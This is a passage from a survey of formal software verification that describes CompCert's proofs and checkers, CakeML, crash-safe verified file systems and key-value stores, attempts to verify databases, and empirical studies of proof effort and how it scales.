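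In this example, every step of one program matches exactly one step of the other. In other passes, one source step can become several. Blazy shows a simple compiler turning x := x + 1 into four instructions for a stack machine: push x, push 1, add, and store the result in x. A source step can also disappear. If infinitely many steps could disappear in a row, a compiler could replace an endless loop with a program that stops. The proof therefore attaches a whole number to each source state and shows that the number falls whenever a step disappears. Since the number cannot fall forever, the compiled code must eventually take a step.

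Passes that rearrange memory are harder to prove correct. CompCert models memory as separate blocks, and a pointer as a block and a position inside it. In the C program every variable has its own block, but later passes merge blocks, so the relation between program states before and after a pass must track where each block went. Inlining, which replaces a call to a function with a copy of its body, merges the memory of the two functions. Monniaux and Six (2021) report in *Simple, light, yet formally verified, global common subexpression elimination and loop-invariant code motion* that inlining takes about 560 lines of code and 2,100 lines of proof.

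### Checking results instead of proving algorithms

Some passes use an unverified algorithm to produce a result, which a verified checker then accepts or rejects. The checker is proved to accept a result T for a source program S only if T preserves the behaviour of S. The algorithm and checker together therefore count as a verified pass.

Register allocation was CompCert's first important example. Processors have few registers, so variables must share them. In the original three-line program, x and y can share a register because the program doesn't use x after computing y. But n needs its own register because line 3 still reads it. The compiler draws a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two that must not share. Choosing registers then means colouring the graph so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour.

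Good colouring methods are complicated and hard to prove correct. Leroy left the colouring to unverified OCaml code and verified a checker, whose proof is trivial. The checker looks for edges whose two ends have the same colour, and checks that integers and floating-point numbers go to the right kind of register. If a check fails, compilation stops with an error.

The rest of the pass still needed a simulation proof. Its relation between states must require a variable to equal the contents of its register only if the program may still use the variable's value. Requiring this of every variable would fail after line 2, when x is 4 but the register it shares with y holds 6.

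The method saves most when the algorithm is much more complicated than the check. Software pipelining, for instance, speeds up a loop by starting one round before the previous one has finished. Tristan and Leroy built a checker for it. Write B for the original loop body. The optimiser produces a start-up section P, a repeated middle section M and a final section E. The checker establishes two main facts, for fixed numbers a and b:

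- P followed by E does the same as a copies of B.
- M followed by E does the same as E followed by b copies of B.

Suppose the new loop runs M n times between P and E. By the second fact, E can move ahead of each M in turn, with b copies of B after E replacing that M. This gives P, E and then bn copies of B, which by the first fact equals a + bn copies of B. Two comparisons of straight-line code therefore prove the equivalence for every n, and the check doesn't depend on how the optimiser arranged the instructions.

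Developers can also change the algorithm without changing the proof. In CompCert-KVX, an extended version of the compiler, unverified code copies instructions, for example to separate the first iteration of a loop from the rest, and identifies the original of each copy. The checker compares each copy with its original and confirms that their successors correspond. Monniaux and Six point out that a bug in the copying code could make programs slower but never incorrect.

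The drawback is that the check runs at every compilation and may reject a correct result. CompCert's developers evidently found this acceptable, since version 2.0 in 2013 introduced a new register allocator whose results are checked this way. The seL4 team applied the same principle to check GCC's output, but with unverified checking tools.

### Size and effort

The verified parts of CompCert are functions written in Rocq's programming language. The team could prove theorems about these functions directly in Rocq, without the proofs about pointers and bytes that seL4's C code required. A tool translates the functions into OCaml to produce a runnable compiler.

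Four publications between 2009 and 2016 give totals:

| Year | What the compiler covered | Lines of Rocq | Person-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Cminor to PowerPC assembly | 37,000 | 2 |
| 2009 | Clight, a large subset of C, to PowerPC assembly | 42,000 | 3 |
| 2011 | A larger subset of C; PowerPC, Arm and x86 | 50,000 | 4 |
| 2016 | Almost all of C99; the same processors | 100,000 | 6 |

The last row is the source of the often-cited figure of "100,000 lines and six person-years". It implies that the team added 50,000 lines in two person-years after 2011, twice the earlier pace. Reuse of existing libraries may explain part of this, but Leroy and colleagues don't break down the total, so the total is best read as a rough estimate.

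In 2009, CompCert's 42,000 lines were 14 per cent compiler, 10 per cent semantics of the languages, and 76 per cent proof. That is about 5.4 lines of proof for each line of compiler, against 27 for seL4. The two ratios are hard to compare, because a line of Rocq and a line of C do different amounts of work.

Much of the effort went into translations that textbooks treat as obvious. In the 2009 back end, the harder passes, such as register allocation and stack layout, took 2,000 to 3,000 lines each, while simple optimisations took fewer than 1,500. Supporting a second processor took little effort. Moving the compiler and its proof to Arm took about three weeks, plus three more to separate the processor-specific parts, and added 8,800 lines. About three quarters of the existing development did not depend on the processor.

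Leroy wrote that building proofs in Rocq was "surprisingly addictive, in a videogame kind of way". Blazy told Kamburjan in 2024 that verified compilers were out of reach for automated provers, partly because a proof may need extra data structures to express its invariants. Blazy said this before an AI agent wrote the proof of a pass in the CertiRocq compiler.

### Speed of the compiled programs

In 2009, Leroy compared CompCert with GCC 4.0.1 on 17 small programs, including ones for encryption, compression and ray tracing. CompCert's code ran more than twice as fast as GCC's unoptimised code. On average, it was 7 per cent slower than GCC's code at optimisation level 1 and 12 per cent slower than GCC's code at level 2. Leroy warned that the set of programs was too small for firm conclusions.

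The 2016 figures for PowerPC and Arm are slightly worse, with CompCert's code running about 10 per cent slower than GCC's at level 1, 15 per cent slower at level 2 and 20 per cent slower at level 3. On 32-bit x86, which has few registers, CompCert's code was about 20 per cent slower than GCC's at level 1. The gap was wider on large matrix calculations because CompCert had no aggressive loop optimisations. The published chart uses GCC 4.1.2, from 2007, so these figures do not show how CompCert compares with current compilers.

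CompCert's compiled code is a large improvement in speed for developers who would otherwise turn optimisation off, as some do for aircraft software, but its speed is a drawback for others. Monniaux and Six report that seL4 ran too slowly once it was adapted to CompCert.

### What lies outside the theorem

CompCert's trusted computing base has several parts:

- **The definitions of C and assembly language.** If CompCert's definition of C differs from what programmers expect, the compiler may faithfully preserve the wrong meaning. To help people test the definition, CompCert includes an interpreter that runs C programs according to it and stops at undefined behaviour.
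- **The first and last stages.** These include the preprocessor, some rewriting of C features, the assembler and the linker. The CompCert project's news page dates the verified parser to 2014 and the verified type checker to 2015. A separate tool, Valex, compares finished PowerPC programs with the assembly code that CompCert intended.
- **The route from Rocq to a running compiler.** This consists of the translation into OCaml and the OCaml compiler.
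- **Rocq itself.**

Monniaux and Boulmé (2022) examined these parts in *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler*. They cite a finding that Rocq has had about one critical bug a year, but consider it highly unlikely that CompCert's developers would accidentally exploit one. They knew of no bug in the translation to OCaml that could make CompCert miscompile a program, but they note that CompCert may be the only major project to use that translation, so it has had little testing.

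They also describe a subtler risk that arises when verified code calls unverified code. In Rocq, a function always gives the same result for the same input, but an OCaml function can keep a counter and return a different number each time. If Rocq code calls that function twice and compares the results, it is possible to prove in Rocq that they are equal, yet they will differ when the program runs. CompCert calls unverified OCaml functions, including the one that allocates registers. Some are simple enough for a reader to see that they keep no state between calls, but the register allocator has a few variables that persist.

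Random testing and later use revealed errors in CompCert's trusted parts that had produced wrong code. Users can reduce their exposure to such errors by avoiding the compiler's unproved extensions. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control system whose developers strictly avoid them.

### CakeML: a compiler that compiles itself

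CakeML removes two items from that list, the assembler and the outside compiler. It is a version of the functional language ML, with a compiler verified in the proof assistant HOL4. *The verified CakeML compiler backend* (Tan, Myreen and colleagues, 2019) describes how the compiler translates programs through 12 intermediate languages to machine code, so users need no assembler. The compiler supports six processor architectures, and its proofs use detailed models of their instruction sets.

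Programs in functional languages rely on a run-time system, which among other things reclaims memory that the program no longer uses. Leroy pointed out in *Compiler verification for fun and profit* that the compiler and this system must be verified together. Tan and colleagues explain that the machine code CakeML generates includes a verified garbage collector and a verified library for arithmetic on numbers of any size.

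A verified compiler is itself a program that something must compile. CompCert relies on OCaml for this. The CakeML team avoided the problem in three steps:

1. They defined the compiler as a function in HOL4's logic and proved it correct.
2. They translated the same algorithm into CakeML source code.
3. They had HOL4 calculate, inside the logic, what the function produces when its input is that source code.

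The result is the compiler in machine code, with a proof that this code is correct. *Computational Logic* (2017) notes that this works only because HOL4 can handle the compiler's full binary code.

People still have to trust HOL4 and the processor models. HOL4 is written in ML, so in principle CakeML could compile it, and HOL4 would then run on a compiler that was itself verified in HOL4. *Metamath Zero* (2019) reports that this had not happened because CakeML's version of ML lacked features that HOL4 needs. A simpler prover called Candle does run on CakeML, but it could not handle many of the techniques used in CakeML's own correctness proof.

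Other projects have reused CakeML's later stages. *Verifying Device Drivers with Pancake* (2025) presents Pancake, a language for low-level systems code. Its compiler reuses those stages and many of their proofs. The main theorem states that the source program and the machine code perform exactly the same inputs and outputs, provided the machine code has enough stack space.

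## Project reports: verified file systems, key-value stores and databases

After a power failure, a storage system has to continue from whatever it had already written to disk, whereas a kernel can restart with empty memory and a compiler can compile the program again. Developers of storage systems therefore want to prove crash safety, which means that stored data stays consistent if power fails at any moment. The refinement condition used for seL4 compares the states before and after an operation, but a crash also exposes the states in between.

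Disks make this harder because they hold recent writes in a temporary buffer and make them permanent in whatever order is fastest, rather than the order in which programs issued them. A program can issue a sync, a command that waits until all earlier writes are permanent, but syncs are slow.

### A transfer between two disk blocks

Suppose block A holds the balance of one account, 100, and block B holds the balance of another, 50. A program moves 30 between them by writing 70 to A and then 80 to B. If power fails before a sync, the disk may hold any of four combinations:

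| A | B | Total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 150 |
| 70 | 50 | 120 |
| 100 | 80 | 180 |
| 70 | 80 | 150 |

A sync between the two writes would rule out the total of 180, but the disk could still end up with 70 and 50, and the 30 would be gone.

The usual solution is a write-ahead log. The program first writes the new values to a separate area of the disk, the log, and changes A and B only once the log is complete. A commit block records how many log entries are valid and where they belong. The transfer then takes four steps:

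1. Write 70 and 80 to the log, then sync.
2. Write "2 entries, for A and B" to the commit block, then sync.
3. Write 70 to A and 80 to B, then sync.
4. Write "0 entries" to the commit block, then sync.

After a restart, a recovery procedure reads the commit block. If the block lists any entries, the procedure copies them to A and B, syncs, and sets the commit block back to 0. Otherwise it leaves A and B alone. A crash during the transfer can leave nine different disks, where "old" means leftover data from an earlier use of the log:

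| Log | Entries in commit block | A, B after the crash | A, B after recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| old, old | 0 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 70, old | 0 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| old, 80 | 0 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 70, 80 | 0 | 100, 50 | 100, 50 |
| 70, 80 | 2 | 100, 50 | 70, 80 |
| 70, 80 | 2 | 70, 50 | 70, 80 |
| 70, 80 | 2 | 100, 80 | 70, 80 |
| 70, 80 | 2 | 70, 80 | 70, 80 |
| 70, 80 | 0 | 70, 80 | 70, 80 |

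The total after recovery is always 150. Power can also fail during recovery, but recovery only writes the same values to the same places, so the failure leaves the disk in a state already listed in the table, and recovery can safely start over.

Without the sync in step 1, the disk might store the commit block before the log entries, and recovery would copy old data over both balances. The argument also depends on the disk writing each block completely or not at all.

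This example has only two blocks, but a call that changes n blocks without a sync can leave 2^n combinations, too many to list for a real file system.

### FSCQ and crash Hoare logic

Researchers at MIT built FSCQ, the first file system with a machine-checked proof that covers crashes (Chen, Ziegler and colleagues, 2015, *Using Crash Hoare Logic for Certifying the FSCQ File System*). They wrote the file system and its proof in Rocq.

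Crash Hoare logic extends Hoare logic, which describes a procedure by a precondition that must hold before it runs and a postcondition that holds when it finishes. The extension adds a crash condition, which must hold at every moment when power might fail.

In the team's model of a disk, each block has a last-written value and a set of earlier values that a crash might bring back. Write a ↦ ⟨v, S⟩ if block a has last-written value v and set S. Writing a new value v to block a, which last held v0, then has this specification:

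```
write(a, v)
  precondition:     a ↦ ⟨v0, S⟩ ⋆ rest
  postcondition:    a ↦ ⟨v, S ∪ {v0}⟩ ⋆ rest
  crash condition:  either of these
```

The star comes from separation logic, a method for tracking which part of a program owns each piece of memory, or here of the disk. The star means that the disk divides into two separate parts, one matching each description. Since "rest" is the same before and after, the write changes no other block, and a proof about block a can ignore the others.

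After the two writes of the unlogged transfer, the disk matches A ↦ ⟨70, {100}⟩ ⋆ B ↦ ⟨80, {50}⟩. After a crash, each block can hold either of its two values, independently of the other block, which gives the four combinations above. A sync empties both sets.

For the transfer with a log, the precondition is that the balances are 100 and 50, and the postcondition is that they are 70 and 80. The crash condition is that the disk is intact, meaning that recovery would turn it into one of these two states.

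The proof follows the procedure step by step. For each step, it must show that:

- what is known at that point implies the step's precondition;
- the step's crash condition implies the crash condition of the whole procedure.

The facts known at the end must imply the postcondition. The team's tools generate these claims from the code and prove many of them automatically.

The recovery procedure has its own specification. If it starts with an intact disk and finishes, the balances are either both old or both new. If it crashes, the disk is still intact. Its crash condition therefore implies its precondition, so it can restart any number of times. Combining this specification with the transfer's shows that if the transfer finishes, both balances have changed, and if the system crashes and recovers, either both have changed or neither has.

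FSCQ runs every system call as a transaction of this kind. The code for files and directories sits above the log and can treat the disk as if each block had just one value. The team first assumed that disks never delay writes. When they switched to the realistic model, they had to change over half of the log's code and proofs, but nothing in the layers above.

FSCQ has about the same features as the file system of xv6, a small Unix-like kernel. The xv6 file system has about 3,000 lines of C, while FSCQ has 31,397 lines of Rocq, including its program, proofs and the general tools for crash Hoare logic. Several researchers worked on FSCQ for about a year and a half and spent most of that time on specifications and proofs. Rocq took 11 hours to check the proofs.

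Compiling the xv6 source code took 3.7 seconds on FSCQ and 2.2 seconds on ext4, a widely used Linux file system that the team had set to save every change immediately. The unverified xv6 file system also took 3.7 seconds, so verification was not the main reason for the gap. Both FSCQ and the xv6 file system use four syncs per transaction, as in the example above, while ext4 needs two. One sync took about 2.8 milliseconds on the team's solid-state disk.

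The theorem has some gaps. FSCQ runs one system call at a time, so the proof doesn't cover concurrency. The specification also lets FSCQ report that the disk is full when it isn't. A file system that refused every rename request would satisfy the specification of renaming. Users must also trust the Haskell compiler, which turns the extracted program into machine code, and the code that connects FSCQ to Linux. That connecting code is unproved, and testers later found a bug in it.

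### DFSCQ: specifying what a crash may lose

FSCQ makes every change permanent before a system call returns. Most file systems instead collect changes in memory and write them in batches, so a program must call fsync or fdatasync to ensure its data is permanent. They also write file contents directly to their final location, because logging them would mean writing them twice. File contents can therefore reach the disk before or after the related directory changes.

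These shortcuts are easy to get wrong. In ext4, combining two of them could expose deleted data after a crash, and the developers took six years to notice. Proving such a design correct requires an exact statement of what a crash may lose, but POSIX, the standard for Unix-like systems, is vague about this. *Verifying a high-performance crash-safe file system using a tree specification* (Chen, Chajed and colleagues, 2017) gives an exact statement and proves that a new file system, DFSCQ, meets it.

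The specification describes the file system as a sequence of directory trees. Each change to the directory structure adds a tree to the end, and a crash can leave any tree in the sequence. Writing to a file changes its contents in every tree, but a crash may undo the write until the program calls fdatasync. Calling fsync discards every tree except the last.

An editor can save a report by writing the new text to a temporary file and then renaming that file to replace the old report. If the disk stores the rename before the text, a crash can leave an empty report. The editor can prevent this by calling fdatasync before the rename. Calling fsync on the directory afterwards ensures that the new version survives a crash. The team proved that a program following this pattern always leaves either the old file or the new one.

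That proof exposed mistakes in the specification. For instance, the team had forgotten to specify that a read returns data from the file. DFSCQ's code was correct, but the theorem about reading guaranteed almost nothing, and Rocq had accepted it. The team noticed only when they tried to use the theorem to prove something about another program.

DFSCQ has 83,927 lines of specification, code and proof, of which 24,032 (29 per cent) came from FSCQ. Five people worked on it part-time over two years, and they estimate the total effort at much less than ten person-years. DFSCQ wrote large files at 103 megabytes per second, compared with 295 for ext4, and created 1,618 small files per second, compared with 4,977 for ext4. It still cannot run system calls concurrently.

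### Yggdrasil: a design that a solver can check

A solver can check every path through a piece of code only if there are finitely many, and it can do so quickly only if there are few. *Push-Button Verification of File Systems via Crash Refinement* (Sigurbjarnarson, Bornholt and colleagues, University of Washington, 2016) presents a file system designed to have few enough paths for a solver to check them all quickly, so that nobody had to write a proof.

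Their toolkit, Yggdrasil, checks crash refinement, which requires every disk state the program can leave, with or without a crash, to be one the specification allows. In the bank example, the specification allows balances of 100 and 50 or of 70 and 80. The version without a log fails because a crash can leave 70 and 50. Yggdrasil then shows the programmer which writes had reached the disk when the power failed.

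Each operation must finish within a fixed number of steps. Most file-system operations do, but the team had to redesign some:

- **Finding a free block** may mean searching the whole disk. Unverified code does the search, and verified code checks that the block it found is free, much as CompCert checks its register allocation.
- **Deleting a large file** may free any number of blocks. The operation therefore only marks the file as deleted, and a separate process frees the blocks later. The team proved that other programs cannot notice this process.

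The team also made the solver's work easier by first putting the log, the file contents and other kinds of data on seven imaginary disks. They then proved that combining the seven disks into one real disk allows no new outcomes.

The resulting file system, Yxv6, has features similar to FSCQ's. It has 250 lines of specification and 1,500 lines of code. The only other input is five lines of invariants. The solver verified the basic version in under a minute. For comparison, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues cite the verification of two operations of another file system, BilbyFs, in Isabelle, which took 9.25 person-months and 13,000 lines of proof.

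The basic version of Yxv6 ran about as fast as FSCQ. A second version, which groups transactions together, was 3 to 150 times faster. Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues proved that this version is a crash refinement of the basic one. But Chen and colleagues objected in the DFSCQ paper that the proof gives no meaningful guarantee of crash safety, because no specification of the whole file system describes how it delays changes. Anyone writing a database on top of Yxv6 needs to know which changes a crash might undo.

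Users must also trust the solver, Z3. To test it, the team repeated the verification with 1,417 versions of Z3 from the previous three years and with two other solvers, and the results always agreed.

### VeriBetrKV: a method borrowed from distributed systems

A key-value store is a simple database that looks up a value, such as a customer's address, from a key, such as the customer's number. The fastest ones use search trees that can grow to any depth, so a program cannot search them in a fixed number of steps. Hance, Lattuada and colleagues therefore gave up full automation in *Storage Systems are Distributed Systems (So Verify Them That Way!)* (2020). They verified their store, VeriBetrKV, in Dafny, supplying invariants and lemmas by hand.

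Hance and colleagues took their method from IronFleet, an earlier project that verified programs running on several computers. IronFleet modelled the whole system as several programs plus a network that can lose, repeat and reorder messages. They replaced the network with a disk that can reorder writes. In their model, a crash returns the program to its starting state. The disk keeps the writes it has confirmed, but a block with an unconfirmed write may hold its old value, its new value or damaged data.

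The VeriBetrKV team proved crash safety as ordinary refinement, without a special logic. Their specification is a dictionary that may return to an earlier version after a crash, but never to one older than the last sync. They also avoided reasoning about crashes during recovery, because the recovery procedure writes nothing to the disk.

VeriBetrKV has 6,373 lines of code and 44,685 lines of proof, or seven lines of proof for each line of code. IronFleet's key-value store had the same ratio, but it was a simpler program, a third of the size, and kept its data only in memory.

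The team also tried to shorten the proof, much of which showed that changing one object in memory did not affect another. They added linear types to Dafny, which ensure that only one variable refers to an object at a time, so Dafny could prove most of these facts automatically. They wrote two components both with and without linear types, and the versions with linear types needed 31 and 37 per cent less proof.

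On a hard disk, VeriBetrKV inserted data 24 times as fast as BerkeleyDB, an older unverified store, but about eight times slower than RocksDB, a highly tuned commercial one. It runs on a single processor core. The theorem rules out wrong answers but not operations that never finish, and the team saw bugs that caused such hangs when running the program.

### Adding concurrency: Perennial, GoJournal and DaisyNFS

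Real storage systems serve many requests at once, which FSCQ, Yxv6 and VeriBetrKV cannot do. Suppose two threads make transfers at the same time, each locking the accounts it needs. In concurrent separation logic, a thread that has locked accounts A and B owns the blocks that store them, so its code can be verified without considering what other threads do. The thread must make the balances add up before it unlocks the accounts, but if power fails halfway through the transfer, it stops before it can do so.

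Chajed, Tassarotti and colleagues extended this kind of logic to handle crashes in Perennial (2019), a framework built in Rocq. In Perennial, a thread owns disk blocks only until a crash, when ownership passes to the recovery procedure. The thread's proof must therefore show at every step that recovery could take over. Their first large example was a mail server written in the programming language Go. Hance and colleagues report that it has 159 lines of code and 3,360 lines of proof. That is 21 lines of proof per line of code, three times VeriBetrKV's ratio.

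The team then organized its work so that developers had to make this effort only once. GoJournal (2021) is a write-ahead log that many threads can use at once. Its proof exposed a serious concurrency bug that many unit tests had missed. An unverified file server built on GoJournal reached at least 90 per cent of the speed of Linux's own server in several tests.

DaisyNFS (2022) is a verified file server that extends GoJournal into a full transaction system. The team proved in Rocq that if code touches shared data only through transactions, people can reason about it as though it ran alone and never crashed. They could therefore verify the rest of the file server in Dafny, which has no support for concurrency or crashes. That part needed only about two lines of proof for each line of code, and the server was at least 60 per cent as fast as Linux's. But users must trust both Rocq and Dafny,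 and also that the two descriptions of the transaction system match.

Kaashoek and Zeldovich's xv6 proof, finished in 2026 with the help of AI agents, also covers crashes during concurrent system calls. It uses Iris, a Rocq framework for concurrent separation logic, which Perennial is also built on.

### PoWER and CapybaraKV: crash safety as a precondition

Crash Hoare logic and Perennial both require special tools. In *PoWER Never Corrupts* (2025), LeBlanc, Lorch and colleagues, some of them at Microsoft, describe a way to prove crash safety in ordinary verifiers. They put a precondition on the operation that writes to storage, rather than a crash condition on every procedure. A program may write only if the system would recover correctly from every state that a crash could then leave.

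In the bank example, the program must not write 70 directly to A, because a crash could leave balances of 70 and 50. It may write 70 to the log, because recovery ignores the log until the commit block lists entries. Once the commit block is permanent, the program may write to A, because recovery would finish the transfer after a crash. An ordinary verifier can check these rules without new logic, because it already checks the precondition of every call.

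The group used this method to verify CapybaraKV, a key-value store written in Rust for persistent memory, which keeps its contents without power. They did the proofs in the automated verifier Verus, and used the same method to verify a smaller program in Dafny. *VeruSAGE-Bench* (Yang, Hawblitzel and colleagues, 2025) has since tested language models on proof tasks, 63 of them from a verified persistent-memory storage system.

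### What reuse saved

The table compares the projects for which separate counts or a ratio of code and proof are available. FSCQ and DFSCQ are missing because their code and proofs are mixed together.

| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof-to-code ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BilbyFs, two operations | 1,350 | 13,000 | 9.6 |
| Yxv6 | 1,500 | 5 | 0.003 |
| Perennial's mail server | 159 | 3,360 | 21 |
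| VeriBetrKV | 6,373 | 44,685 | 7 |
| DaisyNFS, above the transaction system | – | – | about 2 |

The low ratios for Yxv6 and DaisyNFS have different causes. Yxv6's developers avoided proof by accepting limits on the design, and anyone who wants a deeper search tree or concurrency has to give up the method. DaisyNFS's developers relied on an existing, difficult proof of a transaction system. The ratio leaves out that proof, but other programs can use the transaction system without proving it again.

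Reusing finished proofs like this was fairly rare and happened mainly within one group and its own tools. Groups borrowed ideas from each other more easily. FSCQ's developers followed CompCert in checking the result of an unverified algorithm, in their case one that chose which blocks to drop from memory. Hance and colleagues adopted IronFleet's way of modelling a system, so they did not have to invent a logic for crashes, but they still had to write nearly 45,000 lines of proof.

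### How much of a database has anyone verified?

A relational database stores data in tables and answers queries written in SQL. Besides storing data safely, it must interpret each query, find a fast way to answer it, and keep simultaneous transactions from interfering with one another.

Malecha, Morrisett and colleagues attempted a small but complete system in *Toward a Verified Relational Database Management System* (2010). They used Rocq to specify relational algebra, the mathematical operations on tables that underlie SQL, and proved that their program carries out these operations correctly. The program stores tables as B+ trees, a kind of search tree common in databases. It also has a simple query optimiser, which rewrites a query as an equivalent but faster one. For example, if a query combines two tables and then keeps only the customers in Paris, it is usually faster to pick out those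 customers first. The team proved that these rewrites never change the answer. The system kept its tables in memory, and the team left concurrent transactions and crash recovery to future work.

Real SQL is also more complicated than relational algebra, partly because of NULL, the marker for a missing value. Suppose one table contains the number 1 and another contains only NULL. A query for the numbers in the first table that are NOT IN the second returns nothing, because comparing 1 with NULL gives unknown and SQL keeps only rows for which the condition is true. The same query written with EXCEPT returns 1. An optimiser that replaced one form with the other would give wrong answers.

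Benzaken and Contejean precisely defined the meaning of SQL queries, including NULL, grouping and nested queries, in *A Coq Mechanised Formal Semantics for Realistic SQL Queries* (2019). They also proved that these queries correspond to a version of relational algebra that allows duplicate rows, which provides a sound basis for verifying an optimiser. The work doesn't cover how a database stores or updates data or recovers from a crash.

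Chang, Jung and colleagues used Perennial to verify vMVCC (2023), a library that runs many transactions at once on data in memory and makes them behave as if they had run one at a time. *Reducing Crash Recoverability to Reachability* (2016) presents Eleven82, a tool that looks for crash-recovery bugs in C programs or proves there are none. It gave results within minutes, but only on fragments of PostgreSQL, SQLite and other widely used systems.

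No full relational database appears to have been proved correct by December 2026, with or without AI. Such a proof would have to cover SQL, the optimiser, concurrent transactions and crash recovery in one system. Researchers have verified versions of each part, but in separate programs, and nobody has yet joined their specifications together. Existing databases are also much larger than the systems in this section. SQLite, one of the smaller ones, has more than 150,000 lines of C, over twenty times as many as VeriBetrKV. Amazon's engineers faced a similar problem of scale with ShardStore, part of its cloud storage service, and mostly tested the code against simple models instead of proving it correct.

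## Measurements of proof effort, cost and maintenance

To estimate the cost of verifying a new system, people have to compare finished projects, but few teams have published enough figures to compare. The table below adds three systems to those already described. CertiKOS is a kernel for machines with several processor cores. SeKVM is a version of Linux's hypervisor, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine. Ironclad is a set of secure server applications written in Dafny.

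The line counts for these three and for seL4 come from *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post by the seL4 developer Gernot Heiser on the blog microkerneldude. The person-years for CertiKOS and Ironclad come from *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (2026), a survey by Huang, Ebersold and colleagues. A dash means none of the sources used here gives a figure.

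| System | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Proof-to-code ratio | Person-years | Property proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 (2009) | 8,500 | 165,000 | 19 | 11 | Functional correctness |
| CertiKOS | 6,500 | 95,000 | 15 | 2 | Functional correctness and security |
| BilbyFs, two operations | 1,350 | 13,000 | 9.6 | 0.8 | Functional correctness |
| VeriBetrKV | 6,400 | 44,700 | 7 | – | Functional correctness and crash safety |
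| SeKVM | 3,800 | 24,000 | 6.4 | – | Protection of each virtual machine's data |
| CompCert (2009) | 5,900 | 32,000 | 5.4 | 3 | Semantic preservation |
| Ironclad | 7,000 | 33,000 | 4.8 | 3 | Functional correctness and security |

### Why the rows are hard to compare

The person-year figures cover different work. The figure for seL4 excludes kernel design and the general proof tools, while the figure for CompCert includes writing the compiler. CertiKOS was developed from a smaller kernel, for which Huang and colleagues list another person-year.

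People also count lines differently. The ratio of 27 given earlier for seL4 includes libraries and generated proofs. Counting only the two refinement proofs lowers it to 22, and dividing by 8,500 lines of code instead of the 7,500 verified lines lowers it further to 19. For Ironclad, Huang and colleagues list 85,000 lines, while Heiser lists 7,000. Heiser's post also corrects a published comparison that gave an unnamed Rust system a ratio of 7.5. Updated counts from the paper's authors lowered the ratio to 2.3.

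Even with perfect counting, a stronger theorem needs a longer proof. Heiser's example is a function that sorts a list of numbers. If the specification requires only that the output is in increasing order and as long as the input, a function that ignores the numbers in its input and returns 0, 1, 2 and so on satisfies it. Requiring every number in the output to occur in the input rules this out, but still allows 1, 0, 1 to become 0, 0, 1. A full specification must also require each number to occur equally often in both lists. Each added requirement lengthens the proof while the code stays the same, so a high ratio of proof to code can reflect a thorough specification rather than inefficient work.

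Heiser considers the size of the specification more informative than the size of the code. seL4's specification has 4,900 lines, CertiKOS's has 1,400 and SeKVM's has 1,700. That gives seL4 34 lines of proof per line of specification, compared with 68 for CertiKOS and 14 for SeKVM, so by this measure seL4 is no longer the worst of the three. Heiser has an interest in that result, and specifications, like code, can be wordy or terse, but the sorting example applies to any system.

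### How effort grows with size

Length was a good guide to effort in nine projects from the seL4 group, six of them proofs and three specifications. *Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared each project's final number of lines with the person-weeks spent on it and found a nearly linear relationship. Length accounted for 91 per cent of the variation in effort, according to a 2017 summary by Klein and colleagues. The fit was just as good for 24 individual contributions with self-reported hours, although the number of lines per week was significantly different.

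The table suggests that the number of lines of proof written per person-year is roughly constant within a group but not between groups. The seL4 team wrote about 15,000, and colleagues working on BilbyFs wrote about 17,000. The figure is about 11,000 for both CompCert and Ironclad, and almost 48,000 for CertiKOS.

Nobody knows how long a proof will be until it is finished, so a project manager needs something to measure earlier. Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015), in *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, tried the size of the statement to be proved. They analysed 15,018 lemmas with about 215,000 lines of proof, taken from four parts of the seL4 proof and two other Isabelle projects. They used these measures:

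- The size of a statement is the number of different definitions needed to state it, including definitions used inside other definitions.
- The size of a proof is the number of lines needed to prove the statement, including the proofs of all the project's lemmas it relies on.

In each project, the size of the proof grew roughly with the square of the size of the statement. The fit was loose at first because some statements mention large definitions whose content doesn't affect the proof. For example, "the kernel's state is valid or it is not valid" may involve hundreds of definitions, but it follows from logic alone. The fit became much closer once Matichuk and colleagues ignored definitions that the proof never used. For the largest set of seL4 invariants, the curve then accounted for 94 per cent of the variation in proof size. This correction requires a finished proof, so a manager could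 only guess at it in advance.

Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on Isabelle's public archive in *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*. The curve fitted well for only about 50 of some 200 projects, but most of those 50 were about software. Even among the best fits, the coefficient of the squared term ranged from 0.07 to 21.29. They concluded that this measure alone cannot predict the size of a proof.

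A kernel's proof should grow roughly with the square of the number of features. If each of the kernel's k operations must preserve all n invariants, the proof has to cover n × k combinations. Doubling the number of features tends to double both n and k, which quadruples the number of combinations.

Suppose this applied to whole systems. A kernel with a specification twice as long as seL4's would then need 660,000 lines of proof instead of 165,000, and 44 person-years instead of 11. For small statements the growth is milder, because the fitted curves also have a linear part. For a project on a Java-like language, Blanchette and colleagues found approximately

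lines of proof = 0.12x² + 16.5x + 283,

where x is the size of the statement. Doubling x from 50 to 100 raises the result from about 1,400 lines to 3,100, a factor of 2.2. Doubling it from 300 to 600 raises it from about 16,000 to 53,000, a factor of 3.3.

Applying results about lemmas to whole systems is an extrapolation. Klein and colleagues support one step with a third study, which found that seL4's system calls with longer specifications had proportionally longer C code. But they warn that the three studies measured different things, and that the findings of the first and third have little support outside seL4.

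### What modular design could save

If proof effort grows with the square of specification length, dividing a system into independent parts should save a lot of work. Verifying the whole system at once takes some effort V. Each of k equal parts has a specification 1/k as long and so takes V/k². All k parts together take k × V/k² = V/k. The doubled kernel above would take 22 person-years if verified as two independent halves, instead of 44 as a whole.

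Heiser calls this argument vastly over-simplified. The parts need specifications of their own interfaces, and somebody must prove that the parts work together. If each half needed 60 per cent of the original specification instead of 50, the total for both would be 2 × 0.6² = 72 per cent of V, not counting the work of combining them.

Some systems are also hard to divide, as seL4 was. Heiser describes a microkernel as the "black gunk" left after removing all the easy parts of a kernel. *Lessons Learned From Microkernel Verification* (2012) similarly reports that modularisation gave only limited help in finding the extra specifications needed for the proof of PikeOS, another microkernel.

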